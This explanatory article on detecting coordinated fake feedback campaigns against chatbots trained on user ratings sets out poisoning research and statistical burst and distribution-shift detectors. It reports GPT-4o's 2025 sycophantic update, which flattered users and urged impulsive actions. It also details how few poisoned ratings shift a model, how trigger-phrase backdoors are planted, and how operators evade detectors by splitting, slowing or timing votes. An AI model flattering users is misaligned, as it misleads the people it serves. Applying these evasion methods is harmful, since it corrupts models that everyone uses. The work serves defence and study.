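# Detecting coordinated inauthentic feedback campaigns

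## What a coordinated feedback campaign is and what it leaves in the data

In a coordinated inauthentic feedback campaign, several accounts pose as unconnected users while acting together to change an AI system that learns from its users' ratings and conversations. The concept comes from trust and safety, the work that online platforms do against spam, fake reviews and other abuse. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who do that work, attributes the problem to the way most platforms aggregate user input, which lets users who act in unison use the combined result for purposes the platform considers illegitimate. AI companies that train chatbots on user feedback also aggregate it. A campaign on a review site changes a score on a page, but one aimed at a chatbot can change the answers that everyone receives, including people who never rate anything.

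### How feedback becomes training data

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations. Developers then adjust the model using rewards, which are numerical ratings of its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. When the rewards come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

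How much a campaign could achieve with thumbs ratings, the simplest kind of user feedback, depends a good deal on how the provider uses them. A provider can train directly on answers that users marked good or bad, or it can build a separate model that predicts which answers users will like. Meta took the second route for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that take a conversation and a candidate answer and estimate the probability of a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment or some other reaction. In the end, the team used only two of these estimates to select training examples: the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user continues chatting within ten minutes. The signals from real users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so comparisons by trained annotators supplied the main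 reward.

A pairwise vote records which of two answers a user prefers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, set out the usual way of turning such votes into rewards, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer $x$ a reward $R(x)$ and takes the probability that a voter prefers $y$ to $x$ to be

$$\Pr(y \succ x) = \frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{R(x)} + e^{R(y)}}$$

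Training then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. If 75 of 100 voters prefer $y$ to $x$, the gap $R(y) - R(x)$ that best fits their votes is $\ln(75/25)$, or about 1.1. Adding 50 fake votes for $x$ ties the count at 75 each, and the gap falls to zero.

Users give feedback in conversation even when they don't press a button. The company behind the coding tool Cursor watches how programmers respond to its Composer model and turns those responses into rewards. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. The reported measures include how often an edit stays in the user's code and how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Automatic tests check each version for regressions before release, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for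 anyone to investigate an odd pattern in the feedback itself.

The feedback stream is the time-ordered record of all these ratings and conversations. Each event can include an account identifier, a time, the prompt, the answer, the rating, any text the user wrote, and connection data such as a network address or device type. Some streams are less detailed than others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses ratings of Anthropic's Claude in which a thumb applies to a whole conversation, so an analyst cannot tell which answer the user had in mind. Training on thumbs requires only the prompt, the answer and the rating, but detecting campaigns also requires the account and the time, and often the connection data. A provider that deletes those fields before anyone has looked for campaigns loses much of the evidence.

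### Two properties that are easy to confuse

Feedback can be coordinated, inauthentic or both. It is coordinated when people give it by arrangement with others, which they can do honestly. It is inauthentic when it misrepresents who is giving it, how many they are or what they experienced.

| | Inauthentic | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinated** | One operator runs 50 accounts that pose as separate customers and downvote the same topic | Members of a patients' group agree to report a fault that each of them has met |
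| **Not coordinated** | A lone user downvotes correct answers and complains of errors that never occurred | Thousands of strangers downvote the assistant on the morning after a bad update |

Only the top left cell is a campaign. The coordination in question is between accounts, so one person with 50 accounts counts.

Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, draw much the same line for social networks. They ask separately whether the actors are inauthentic, whether their interactions show coordination, and whether anyone has disclosed what is going on. They rate coordination without concealment as unlikely to be strategic deception, and warn that apparent coordination can arise spontaneously, for instance when many people post about the same event. They rate coordination with concealment as likely deception, even when every participant is a real person. Their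 example is brigading, in which members of one online community vote en masse in another community's poll. They also make an exception for people who must hide their identities, such as those living under totalitarian regimes, because an anonymous account misrepresents nothing unless it pretends to be somebody else.

The Integrity Institute's broader definition also counts collaboration between real users as coordinated inauthentic activity when the platform does not regard their purpose as legitimate. This is risky for a feedback stream because a provider could then classify unwelcome complaints as abuse. Requiring misrepresentation avoids that risk but makes campaigns harder to identify. Times, ratings and shared targets are evidence of coordination, but much weaker evidence of misrepresentation, since honest and dishonest groups can leave the same traces. Malkamäki and colleagues concede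 that an observer usually cannot verify intent directly, and recommend accumulating several kinds of evidence instead of trusting any single indicator.

### How few ratings it takes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few hundred dishonest ratings could influence a model when most ratings were honest. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers, as any user can, but had no access to the training process and could not dictate the model's words. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker.

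The attack raised the rate at which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in multiple-choice questions from 5% to up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. When asked to write programs, the attacked model produced an insecure pattern in 60% of its answers. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of overall quality would not have revealed the attack. The effect reached statistical significance at 100 poisoned ratings and depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings on unrelated subjects push it in other directions and so do not cancel them.

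The results have limits as evidence about large commercial systems. The false claims about the animal and the markets mostly failed to appear when questions were open-ended rather than multiple-choice. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, they appeared in 16% of answers. The main experiments used a training method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Under a different method, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls the two methods comparable, which overstates their similarity. Commercial providers may also have safeguards that outsiders cannot test.

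In other experiments, attackers need few examples because they have more power. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, needed to alter only 0.5% of a preference dataset, roughly 212 of 42,537 examples, to make a model give harmful answers whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They chose those examples using a model trained on the clean data. When they chose at random, they had to alter 4% to 5% of the data to do comparable damage. A group of ordinary users is closer to the random case, and cannot alter other people's ratings.

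The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* is a single user, whose ratings would be inauthentic but not coordinated. A provider can weaken that attack by limiting how many ratings from one account enter training. The obvious way around the limit is to spread the same few hundred ratings over many accounts, each well under the limit, which turns the attack into a coordinated campaign.

### Harm without a campaign

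Ratings can also damage a model without any coordination. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and several other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

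OpenAI's offline tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company relied on the favorable results and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

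Neither report mentions user accounts acting together, so even a perfect campaign detector would have found nothing. *Who's in Charge?* similarly reports that Claude users gave favourable ratings even to conversations that might weaken their own judgement or agency. So a model that gets worse after learning from users is poor evidence of a campaign. A campaign that pushes a model towards something ordinary users already favour, such as flattery, would also be hard to detect because many honest ratings would look the same.

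Far less is public about real campaigns. Attackers did try to corrupt the training data of deployed systems before chatbots were common. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) surveys attacks on classifiers, such as those that sort spam from legitimate mail. The type of training-data poisoning Bursztein observed most often was model skewing, in which the attacker tries to shift the boundary that the classifier draws. For chatbots, the evidence above is experimental. Hillel, Wu, Pathmanathan and their colleagues worked with open models and prepared datasets, and none of them reports a campaign found in the logs of a deployed assistant. Experiments on vote rigging at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by pairwise votes, also don't establish how often anyone tries it on a training pipeline. This lack of reports doesn't prove that campaigns are rare, because only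 the provider holds the logs in which one would appear, and campaigns that nobody detects go unreported.

### Why checks on single examples miss campaigns

Inspecting training examples one at a time and discarding the bad ones is a poor defence for preference data, because there is no correct answer to compare a rating with. Wu and colleagues argue that even a person who screens the data by hand cannot reliably tell a poisoned label from one that reflects an unusual taste. Honest data are noisy too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists difficult judgements and systematic differences between annotators among the ordinary sources of noise.

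Automatic filters have not done much better. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried a spectral method that had worked on image classifiers. It takes the list of numbers a model uses internally to represent each example, finds the direction in which those lists vary most, and removes the examples that line up with it most strongly. Poisoned examples tend to stand apart along that direction in image classifiers, but they did not in the language models, even with 5% of the data poisoned. Wu and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack on a safety dataset, and the attack remained almost 100% effective. Both teams altered labels in existing datasets and did not simulate groups of accounts, so their results apply to campaigns by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because the attacker's examples are individually plausible in both settings.

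A single downvote from a campaign looks like any other downvote. Patterns across events can reveal the campaign, such as how close together they fall, how often the same accounts turn up on the same items, and how alike their comments read. Platforms have mostly looked for patterns of this kind. The Integrity Institute describes the usual approach as a search for clusters of users who behave like one another and unlike the rest of the population. It expects the approach to become less effective over time, because attackers have the easier task and strong incentives, while platforms often profit from the extra activity.

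### A running example, and how to score a detector

In this invented example, 20,000 accounts rate an assistant's answers. Answers about filling in online forms normally receive 200 ratings a day, of which 80% are positive and the other 40 are downvotes.

In case A, one operator controls 50 fake accounts among the 20,000. Over three days, they cast 300 downvotes on the topic, six each, to discourage the assistant from giving a kind of answer the operator dislikes.

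In case B, an update breaks the assistant's output for people who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud to blind users. A member of a mailing list notices and alerts the others. Over three days, 50 of them try the assistant, find the fault for themselves and cast six downvotes each on the topic, 300 in total.

In both cases, if the usual ratings continue, the three days bring 900 ratings instead of 600, and the positive share drops from 80% to 53%. Case A is a campaign, while Case B is genuine minority feedback, meaning honest feedback from a small group whose needs or views differ from those of most users. The provider should want to hear about the problems this group reports.

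To decide whether a pattern is unusual, an analyst needs a description of the usual. A null model is a statistical description of what the data would look like if accounts acted independently. A simple one for this topic treats every rating as a separate draw with a 20% chance of being a downvote. The p-value is the probability, if the null model is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. For an account that rates the topic six times and downvotes every time, it is

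$$0.2^6 = 0.000064$$

or about 1 in 15,600. That sounds damning, but the analyst may have thousands of accounts to check. If all 20,000 rated the topic six times, the null model itself would produce 1.3 such accounts on average. The null model is also too simple, because some honest people are hard to please. A user who dislikes 60% of answers will downvote six in a row about once in 21 tries. A small p-value therefore counts against the null model, and the null model can fail for innocent reasons. In case B each of the 50 screen-reader users has the same p-value as a fake account in case A.

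Most detectors give every account a score and flag those above some threshold. Suppose a detector in case A flags 60 accounts, of which 45 are fake. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, is 45/60, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of honest accounts that it flags, is 15 out of 19,950, or less than 0.1%. When campaign accounts are rare, a detector can have a very low false positive rate and still have poor precision.

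ROC-AUC evaluates the detector's scores without a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random campaign account above a random honest one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 19,950 honest accounts, even a value of 0.99 means that a campaign account has, on average, about 200 honest accounts ranked above it.

All of these measures need a list of accounts known to belong to a campaign, and case B has no such accounts. If the same detector flags 45 of the screen-reader users and the same 15 others, its precision is zero, even though it has responded to the same behaviour in the same way.

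## Detecting bursts in the volume of feedback

In case A, the fake accounts add about 100 ratings a day to a topic that normally receives 200. An analyst can notice this by counting ratings, without reading comments or identifying the raters. A burst is a period in which a topic receives more feedback than would be likely under its null model. To find one, the analyst splits the feedback stream by topic, estimates how many ratings each topic should receive, and measures how far the real count exceeds the estimate.

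Splitting the ratings by topic matters because a campaign is small compared with the whole stream. Suppose the 20,000 accounts cast 20,000 ratings a day across 100 topics of this size. Even if everyone acts independently, the daily total will typically vary by about 141, so 100 extra ratings would not be noticeable. On the forms topic alone, they raise the count by half, from 200 to 300. Finer topics would make them stand out more, but each additional topic adds another chance of a false alarm.

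### The expected count

The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events fall in a fixed period when they occur independently at a steady rate. If the average is $\mu$, the probability of exactly $k$ events is

$$\Pr(X = k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

The standard deviation, a measure of how far counts typically stray from the average, is $\sqrt{\mu}$. For 200 ratings a day it is 14.1. The analyst can therefore score a day with $x$ ratings as

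$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

The 300 ratings a day in case A are 100/14.1, or about 7, standard deviations above the mean. Under the Poisson model, the probability of getting 300 or more ratings in a day is roughly 3 in 100 billion.

Real use varies over the week, however. A topic that averages 200 ratings a day might receive 230 on each weekday and 125 on each day of the weekend. Against a flat average, an ordinary Monday would score 2.1. If a campaign added 100 ratings on a Sunday, the total of 225 would score only 1.8 against the flat average, but 8.9 against the Sunday average. A practical model gives each hour of the week its own average and multiplies it by a slowly changing level that follows growth in the product. It estimates those averages from past weeks, preferably using medians, so that one old burst does not inflate them. For simplicity, the calculations below keep a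 flat average of 200 a day.

### Why real counts vary more than the Poisson model allows

A common rule in industrial quality control is to raise an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above its average. Here that means 243 ratings or more. The rule would give a false alarm on about one day in 570 if ratings followed the Poisson model, but they usually don't, because ratings on one topic are not independent.

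One reason is that people rate several answers in one sitting. Suppose 100 honest users visit the topic on an average day, and each rates two answers. The average count is still 200, but one more or one fewer visitor now changes the count by two, which makes the variance (the square of the standard deviation) 400 instead of 200. The standard deviation rises to 20, and case A scores 5 instead of 7. The limit of 243 now gives a false alarm about one day in 60.

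Restaurant and shop reviews provide evidence that people write several reviews in one sitting. Li, Fei and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, examined the gaps between successive reviews by the same person on Dianping, a Chinese review site. The gaps clustered around two values, about 12 minutes and about 24 days, a two-peaked pattern that a Poisson process with one steady rate cannot produce.

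Counts also vary because of shared causes, such as news or the end of a school term, that can change how many people ask about a topic. If the underlying rate varies with a standard deviation of 10%, the variance for a topic with 200 ratings a day is $200 + 20^2 = 600$, and case A scores 4.1. The effect is worse on busy topics. At 20,000 ratings a day, the Poisson standard deviation is 141, but a 10% change in the rate is 2,000 ratings, or 14 Poisson standard deviations, so a Poisson alarm would go off much of the time.

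Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion and measure it by dividing the variance by the mean, which gives 1 for Poisson counts. *Malware in the Future* (2017) found overdispersion in a record of cyber attacks and took it as a strong sign of bursts. A burst model then flagged 36 of the record's 366 weeks. An analyst can estimate the variance from a topic's history, or fit a negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for the extra variation. Either way, old campaigns left in the history will raise the estimated variance and make the next one harder to detect.

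### Kleinberg's two-state model

Scoring each day separately breaks a long burst into pieces whenever one day happens to be quiet, and it reacts to single busy days that mean nothing. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, developed a way round both problems while looking for structure in his own e-mail. His simplest model assumes that a stream is always in one of two hidden states. In the low state, events arrive at rate $\alpha_0$, and in the high state at a faster rate $\alpha_1$. The gap $x$ before the next event follows the exponential distribution

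$$f_i(x) = \alpha_i e^{-\alpha_i x}$$

where $i$ is 0 or 1. Before each event, the stream changes state with a small probability $p$. The analyst looks for the sequence of states $q$ that best explains the observed gaps $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, which is the sequence with the lowest cost

$$c(q \mid x) = b \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\ln f_{i_t}(x_t)$$

Here $b$ is the number of changes of state and $i_t$ is the state during gap $t$. The sum is smaller when the states fit the gaps well, and the first term adds a penalty for every change. Marking a burst therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the sum by more than the penalties for entering and leaving the high state.

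In the running example, let the low rate be 200 a day, the high rate 300, and $p$ 0.001, so that each change costs $\ln 999$, or 6.9. Over the three days of the campaign, 900 ratings arrive. Explaining them with the high state improves the fit by

$$900 \ln\left(\frac{300}{200}\right) - 3 \times (300 - 200) \approx 65$$

The two state changes carry a total penalty of 13.8, which is less than the gain from the three days, so the model marks them as one burst. A single day with 250 ratings would set off the three-sigma alarm, but the model doesn't mark it as a burst because moving it to the high state gains only 1.4. An isolated day needs at least 281 ratings for the gain to exceed the penalty.

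Kleinberg also gives a version with an unlimited number of states, each faster than the last by a fixed factor, so that it can represent a short, intense burst within a longer, milder one. *Self-organization on social media* (2014) used a factor of two to separate bursts from baseline periods. That factor weakens the signal from a campaign like case A, which raises the rate by only half. Setting the high state at 400 a day instead of 300 reduces the gain over three days from 65 to 24.

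Both versions keep the Poisson assumption within each state. *Tracking Triadic Cardinality Distributions for Burst Detection in Social Activity Streams* (2014) criticizes that assumption, as well as the assumption that the stream contains no spam or bots. The daily rhythm is easier to handle. If the base rate ignores it, the model can mark every busy afternoon as a burst. The analyst can avoid this by measuring each gap between ratings by the number of ratings expected in that time, rather than in minutes.

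Another variant suits a provider that stores feedback in daily batches. *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media* (2016) applies the two states to the fraction of documents that contain a given word, with the high state set at a fixed multiple of the usual fraction. A provider could do the same with the topic's share of all ratings. If a promotion doubles the use of the whole product, every count doubles, but the shares may not change.

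### Adding up small excesses

The operator in case A can avoid detection by spreading the same 300 downvotes over 30 days, ten a day. The daily average then rises from 200 to 210, and the chance of reaching the three-sigma threshold of 243 on any one day is about 1.4%. A daily alarm set at that threshold has only about a one in three chance of going off during the month. Kleinberg's model does no better, because even with a high state set at exactly 210, the 30 days improve the fit by about 7, which is about half the penalty for entering and leaving that state.

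The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is better suited to this. It keeps a running total of each day's excess over the expected count, after subtracting a fixed allowance $K$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_t - K)$$

The total starts at zero, never falls below it, and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold $H$. On ordinary days the allowance $K$ pulls the total back towards zero, but the total climbs during a campaign that adds more than $K$ votes a day. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) sets $K$ at half the shift the test should catch, so $K$ is 5 votes here for a shift of 10 votes a day. Such a shift raises the total by about 5 votes a day on average, so the total needs about two weeks to pass an $H$ of 5 standard deviations, or 71 votes. In the fast version of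 case A, the total gains 95 votes a day and usually passes $H$ on the first day.

To choose a threshold, an analyst needs the average run length, the mean number of days before an alarm. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

$$\text{ARL} = \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the real shift minus the allowance and $b$ is the threshold plus 1.166, both measured in standard deviations. Without a campaign, $\Delta$ is $-5/14.1 = -0.354$ and $b$ is 6.166, so the test raises a false alarm every 292 days on average. With a campaign that adds ten votes a day, $\Delta$ is $+0.354$, and the test takes 13.5 days on average to detect it.

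A large provider may watch 1,000 such topics, and at one false alarm per topic every 292 days, it would get more than three false alarms a day. The formula also assumes normally distributed values with a known average and standard deviation. The table shows the effect of an actual variance that is twice the mean, and the drawback of raising the threshold.

| Variance of daily counts | Threshold (votes) | False alarms a day over 1,000 topics | Average days to detect 10 extra votes a day |
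|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the mean | 71 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Equal to the mean | 133 | 0.14 | 26 |
| Twice the mean | 71 | 17.5 | 12 |
| Twice the mean | 125 | 3.5 | 22 |

The stricter threshold in the second row produces about one false alarm a week, but on average 260 of the 300 votes are already in before it detects the campaign. Even the 13.5-day setting lets about 135 votes through, more than the 100 that measurably changed the small model in *LLM Hypnosis*. If a provider retrains every few hours, a slow campaign can influence many versions of the model before CUSUM detects it, though each version would learn from only a few of the votes.

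Ten extra ratings a day on a topic that normally gets 200 is a 5% increase, and honest use can easily grow by that much. To avoid an alarm each time it does, the provider has to update the expected count from recent data, but an average over the last four weeks will also include the campaign's ratings. By the end of the month, the expected count will have risen to 210 a day. Slower campaigns resemble growth more closely, and no setting of $K$ and $H$ removes that problem.

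### What review sites have done with bursts

Research on fake reviews has mostly used bursts to choose which reviews to examine, then relied on other evidence to identify suspects. In *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) found bursts in the reviews of individual products on Amazon and linked reviewers who appeared in the same burst. They judged each reviewer by signs such as unusual ratings, copied text and a lack of verified purchases, and by how suspicious the linked reviewers were. The method assumes that spammers mostly appear in bursts with other spammers, and genuine reviewers with other genuine reviewers. This assumption fails when a campaign posts its reviews during a burst of genuine ones.

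Other detectors require several measurements to jump together. *Detecting Singleton Review Spammers Using Semantic Similarity* (2016) describes earlier work that looked for periods when the number of reviews, the average rating and the share of one-time reviewers all changed abnormally. *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020) lists the tools for this search: a test for sudden changes in a series, a comparison with typical burst shapes, and a sliding window that looks for a joint burst in every series. For AI feedback, the equivalent series would be the number of ratings on a topic, the share that are positive and the share of accounts rating for the first time. Requiring all three to jump reduces false alarms from ordinary growth, but an operator who uses old accounts with past ratings can keep the share of first-time raters flat.

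Li and colleagues report that spammers on Dianping built up an account's reputation by behaving normally for a time, then used the account in campaigns. The team modelled the gaps between each reviewer's reviews with two states, active and inactive, much as Kleinberg did for whole streams. In both states, the average gap before a genuine review was two to three times as long as before a spam review. Their model used only the times of reviews, yet it outperformed classifiers that used the wording of reviews and other behaviour.

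That is a strong result for such simple data, but the labels came from Dianping's own filter, which combines more than 100 algorithms. If some of those algorithms use timing, the result partly reflects agreement with them. The gaps also come from people who had eaten somewhere or bought something. A chatbot user can honestly rate ten answers in ten minutes, so the Dianping values cannot serve as thresholds for chatbot feedback.

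### The choice of time window

The examples so far used daily counts of ratings. The next table gives scores for both versions of case A with other windows, based on the Poisson model and the assumption that votes arrive evenly through the day.

| Window | Expected ratings | Score, 100 extra a day for 3 days | Score, 10 extra a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 day | 200 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
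| 3 days | 600 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A campaign scores highest when the window is as long as the campaign. An hourly alarm set at three standard deviations would usually miss both versions. The slow version scores high only in the 30-day window, and by then the campaign is over.

The choice of time window also matters when a detector links accounts instead of counting votes. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested windows from 10 seconds to a day on data from 14 known influence campaigns on social networks. It linked two accounts whenever both reposted the same post within the window, and divided the linked accounts into groups. Even with short windows, the campaigns labelled Egypt/UAE and Ghana/Nigeria produced groups made up mostly of campaign accounts in more than 80% of windows. The Armenian campaign and one of two Venezuelan ones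 almost never did with short windows. Longer windows exposed more of the slow campaigns but generally had lower precision, because they also linked ordinary users who had reposted the same thing hours apart.

In that study, Panayiotou and colleagues calculated precision only for windows in which at least one group consisted mostly of campaign accounts, so the high precision of short windows doesn't account for windows in which a detector would have found nothing. Still, the large differences between campaigns qualify the advice in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field. According to the survey, harmful coordination is highly synchronised and short windows can often detect it, while looser human behaviour needs longer ones. An operator who knows this can slow the campaign down. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted artificial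 campaigns in real Telegram messages and found that detectors based on synchrony failed once the campaign staggered its posts.

Overlapping windows seem to matter much less. In principle, they catch actions that happen close together but on either side of a boundary. Panayiotou and colleagues found almost no gain from overlaps of 50% or 80%, but their method already merged neighbouring windows before looking for groups, and that merging may have provided most of the benefit.

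Testing several window lengths and keeping the best requires labelled campaigns, as *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper avoids the choice by giving two accounts' matching actions a weight that shrinks smoothly as the time between them grows. As far as outsiders can tell, a provider has no labelled campaigns for its feedback stream. For counts, it is probably sensible to run a few windows side by side, such as an hour, a day and a month, and accept that each adds its own false alarms across 1,000 topics.

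### Honest causes of bursts

Most large bursts probably have nothing to do with campaigns. Li and colleagues suggest sales promotions and holidays as likely causes of the active spells among genuine reviewers. News can have a far larger effect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected messages from 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025. On 13 June, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, those channels published 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, ten times the median for that summer. Case A multiplies the volume of feedback on the forms topic by only 1.5, so an alarm with a threshold high enough not to be triggered by a day like 13 June would miss it.

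Bursts of feedback on AI products can have honest causes. A new model release brings people back to retry what failed before, and a bad release brings complaints. An outage can stop feedback for several hours and then prompt a surge from annoyed users, or cause a backlog of stored ratings to arrive under one timestamp. An analyst can compare a burst with the dates of such events and check whether it covers many topics at once, as a burst caused by an outage usually would. Comparing dates is less useful for a product updated as often as Cursor's Composer, where almost any burst will follow a release.

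A provider can also build known events into the null model. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) does this for pairs of accounts. One of its null models draws each account's action times from those of everyone who acted on the same item, so a rush to a popular post no longer makes two accounts look coordinated. For counts, the provider can raise the expected number of ratings after a release, but this makes it easier for an operator to hide fake ratings then. If a release raises the expected number of ratings on the forms topic to 2,000, and that estimate has a standard deviation of 10%, 100 fake downvotes amount to only half a standard deviation.

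None of these corrections separates case A from case B. If the ratings in both cases arrive at the same times, the Poisson score, Kleinberg's cost and the CUSUM total will be the same for the fake accounts and the screen-reader users, because all three depend only on the counts and times. The release dates would even mislead the analyst slightly, because case B follows an update but an operator could start case A on the same morning.

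## Detecting shifts in the distribution of ratings

An operator can avoid a burst alarm by submitting fake ratings when a topic is already busy. The fake ratings then barely change the count, but they still change the mix of ratings if they differ from honest users' ratings. A distribution-shift alarm checks for this change by comparing the ratings in a time window with a reference distribution, the mix of ratings expected for the topic when nothing unusual is happening.

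In the running example, approval falls from a reference of 80% to 53% over the three days of case A. If every rating were an independent draw from the reference, the positive share of 900 ratings would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{900}} = 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. The drop of 27 points is therefore 20 standard deviations, while the volume of ratings over the same three days scored 12.2. If the operator spreads the 300 downvotes over 30 days, the month's positive share falls to 76.2%, which scores 7.6 instead of 3.9.

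The advantage is greatest when volume is hard to predict. On a release day with 2,000 expected ratings, 100 fake downvotes are hard to detect from volume, but they lower the positive share to 76.2%, which is 4.4 standard deviations below the reference. However, that score is only as reliable as the reference, and a release can easily change approval by four points without a campaign.

These scores also make the method look better than it is, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. As with counts, the analyst should estimate the variation from the topic's history. The analyst can also run a CUSUM on the daily shares to catch small, lasting shifts.

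### Two distances between distributions

Thumbs ratings have only two values, so the positive share describes them completely. Five-star ratings need a measure that covers the whole histogram. The Wasserstein-1 distance measures how much of one histogram an analyst would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. If the possible ratings are $x_1 < \cdots < x_h$ and $F_P(k)$ is the share of ratings in distribution $P$ that are no higher than $x_k$, the distance is

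$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{h-1} (x_{k+1}-x_k)\,\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

If a thumbs-down counts as 0 and a thumbs-up as 1, the sum has a single term, the difference between the two shares of downvotes, which is 0.467 − 0.2 = 0.267 in case A. On a five-star scale, moving a tenth of the ratings from five stars to four gives a distance of 0.1, and moving them from five stars to one gives 0.4. Both changes would also shift the average rating, but other changes might not. If threes make up 20% of the ratings and equal numbers of ones and fives replace them, the average stays the same, while the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.4.

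The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with no values in common. In case A it is 0.041. It ignores the order of the ratings, so if one-star and four-star ratings were initially equally common, a shift from five stars to one counts the same as a shift from five stars to four. It therefore suits unordered categories, such as the reasons a user can pick from a menu after a thumbs-down.

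### Comparing whole conversations

A histogram of ratings contains nothing about what people wrote. To compare the conversations themselves, an analyst can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, far too many for a histogram. Kernel two-sample tests avoid the problem by working with the similarity between pairs of conversations. A common similarity function, or kernel, is

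$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as close. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

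Here $x$ and $x'$ are conversations from the window under test, and $y$ and $y'$ are conversations from the reference period. If both periods have the same distribution, the three averages cancel. To find a p-value, the analyst pools all the conversations, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the observed one. The analyst should assign whole accounts to the groups, not single conversations, because one person's conversations resemble each other and a few talkative users could otherwise cause a false alarm.

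The test loses power quickly as the campaign's share of the window shrinks. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the conversations comes from the campaign and the rest match the reference, $\text{MMD}^2$ is $\varepsilon^2$ times its value for a window that contains only the campaign. In case A, a third of the conversations are fake, so $\text{MMD}^2$ is a ninth of the campaign-only value. In the 30-day version, 300 of the 6,300 conversations are fake, so it is 1/441 of that value. The longer window reduces sampling noise by a factor of about seven, but it reduces the signal by a factor of 49.

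An analyst can recover some of that loss by comparing only the downvoted conversations with earlier downvoted ones. The campaign then accounts for 300 of 420 conversations in the fast version and 300 of 1,500 in the slow one. This comparison also reduces alarms from harmless changes in what people ask about, such as different questions about forms near a tax deadline.

### Why clean data produce a positive distance

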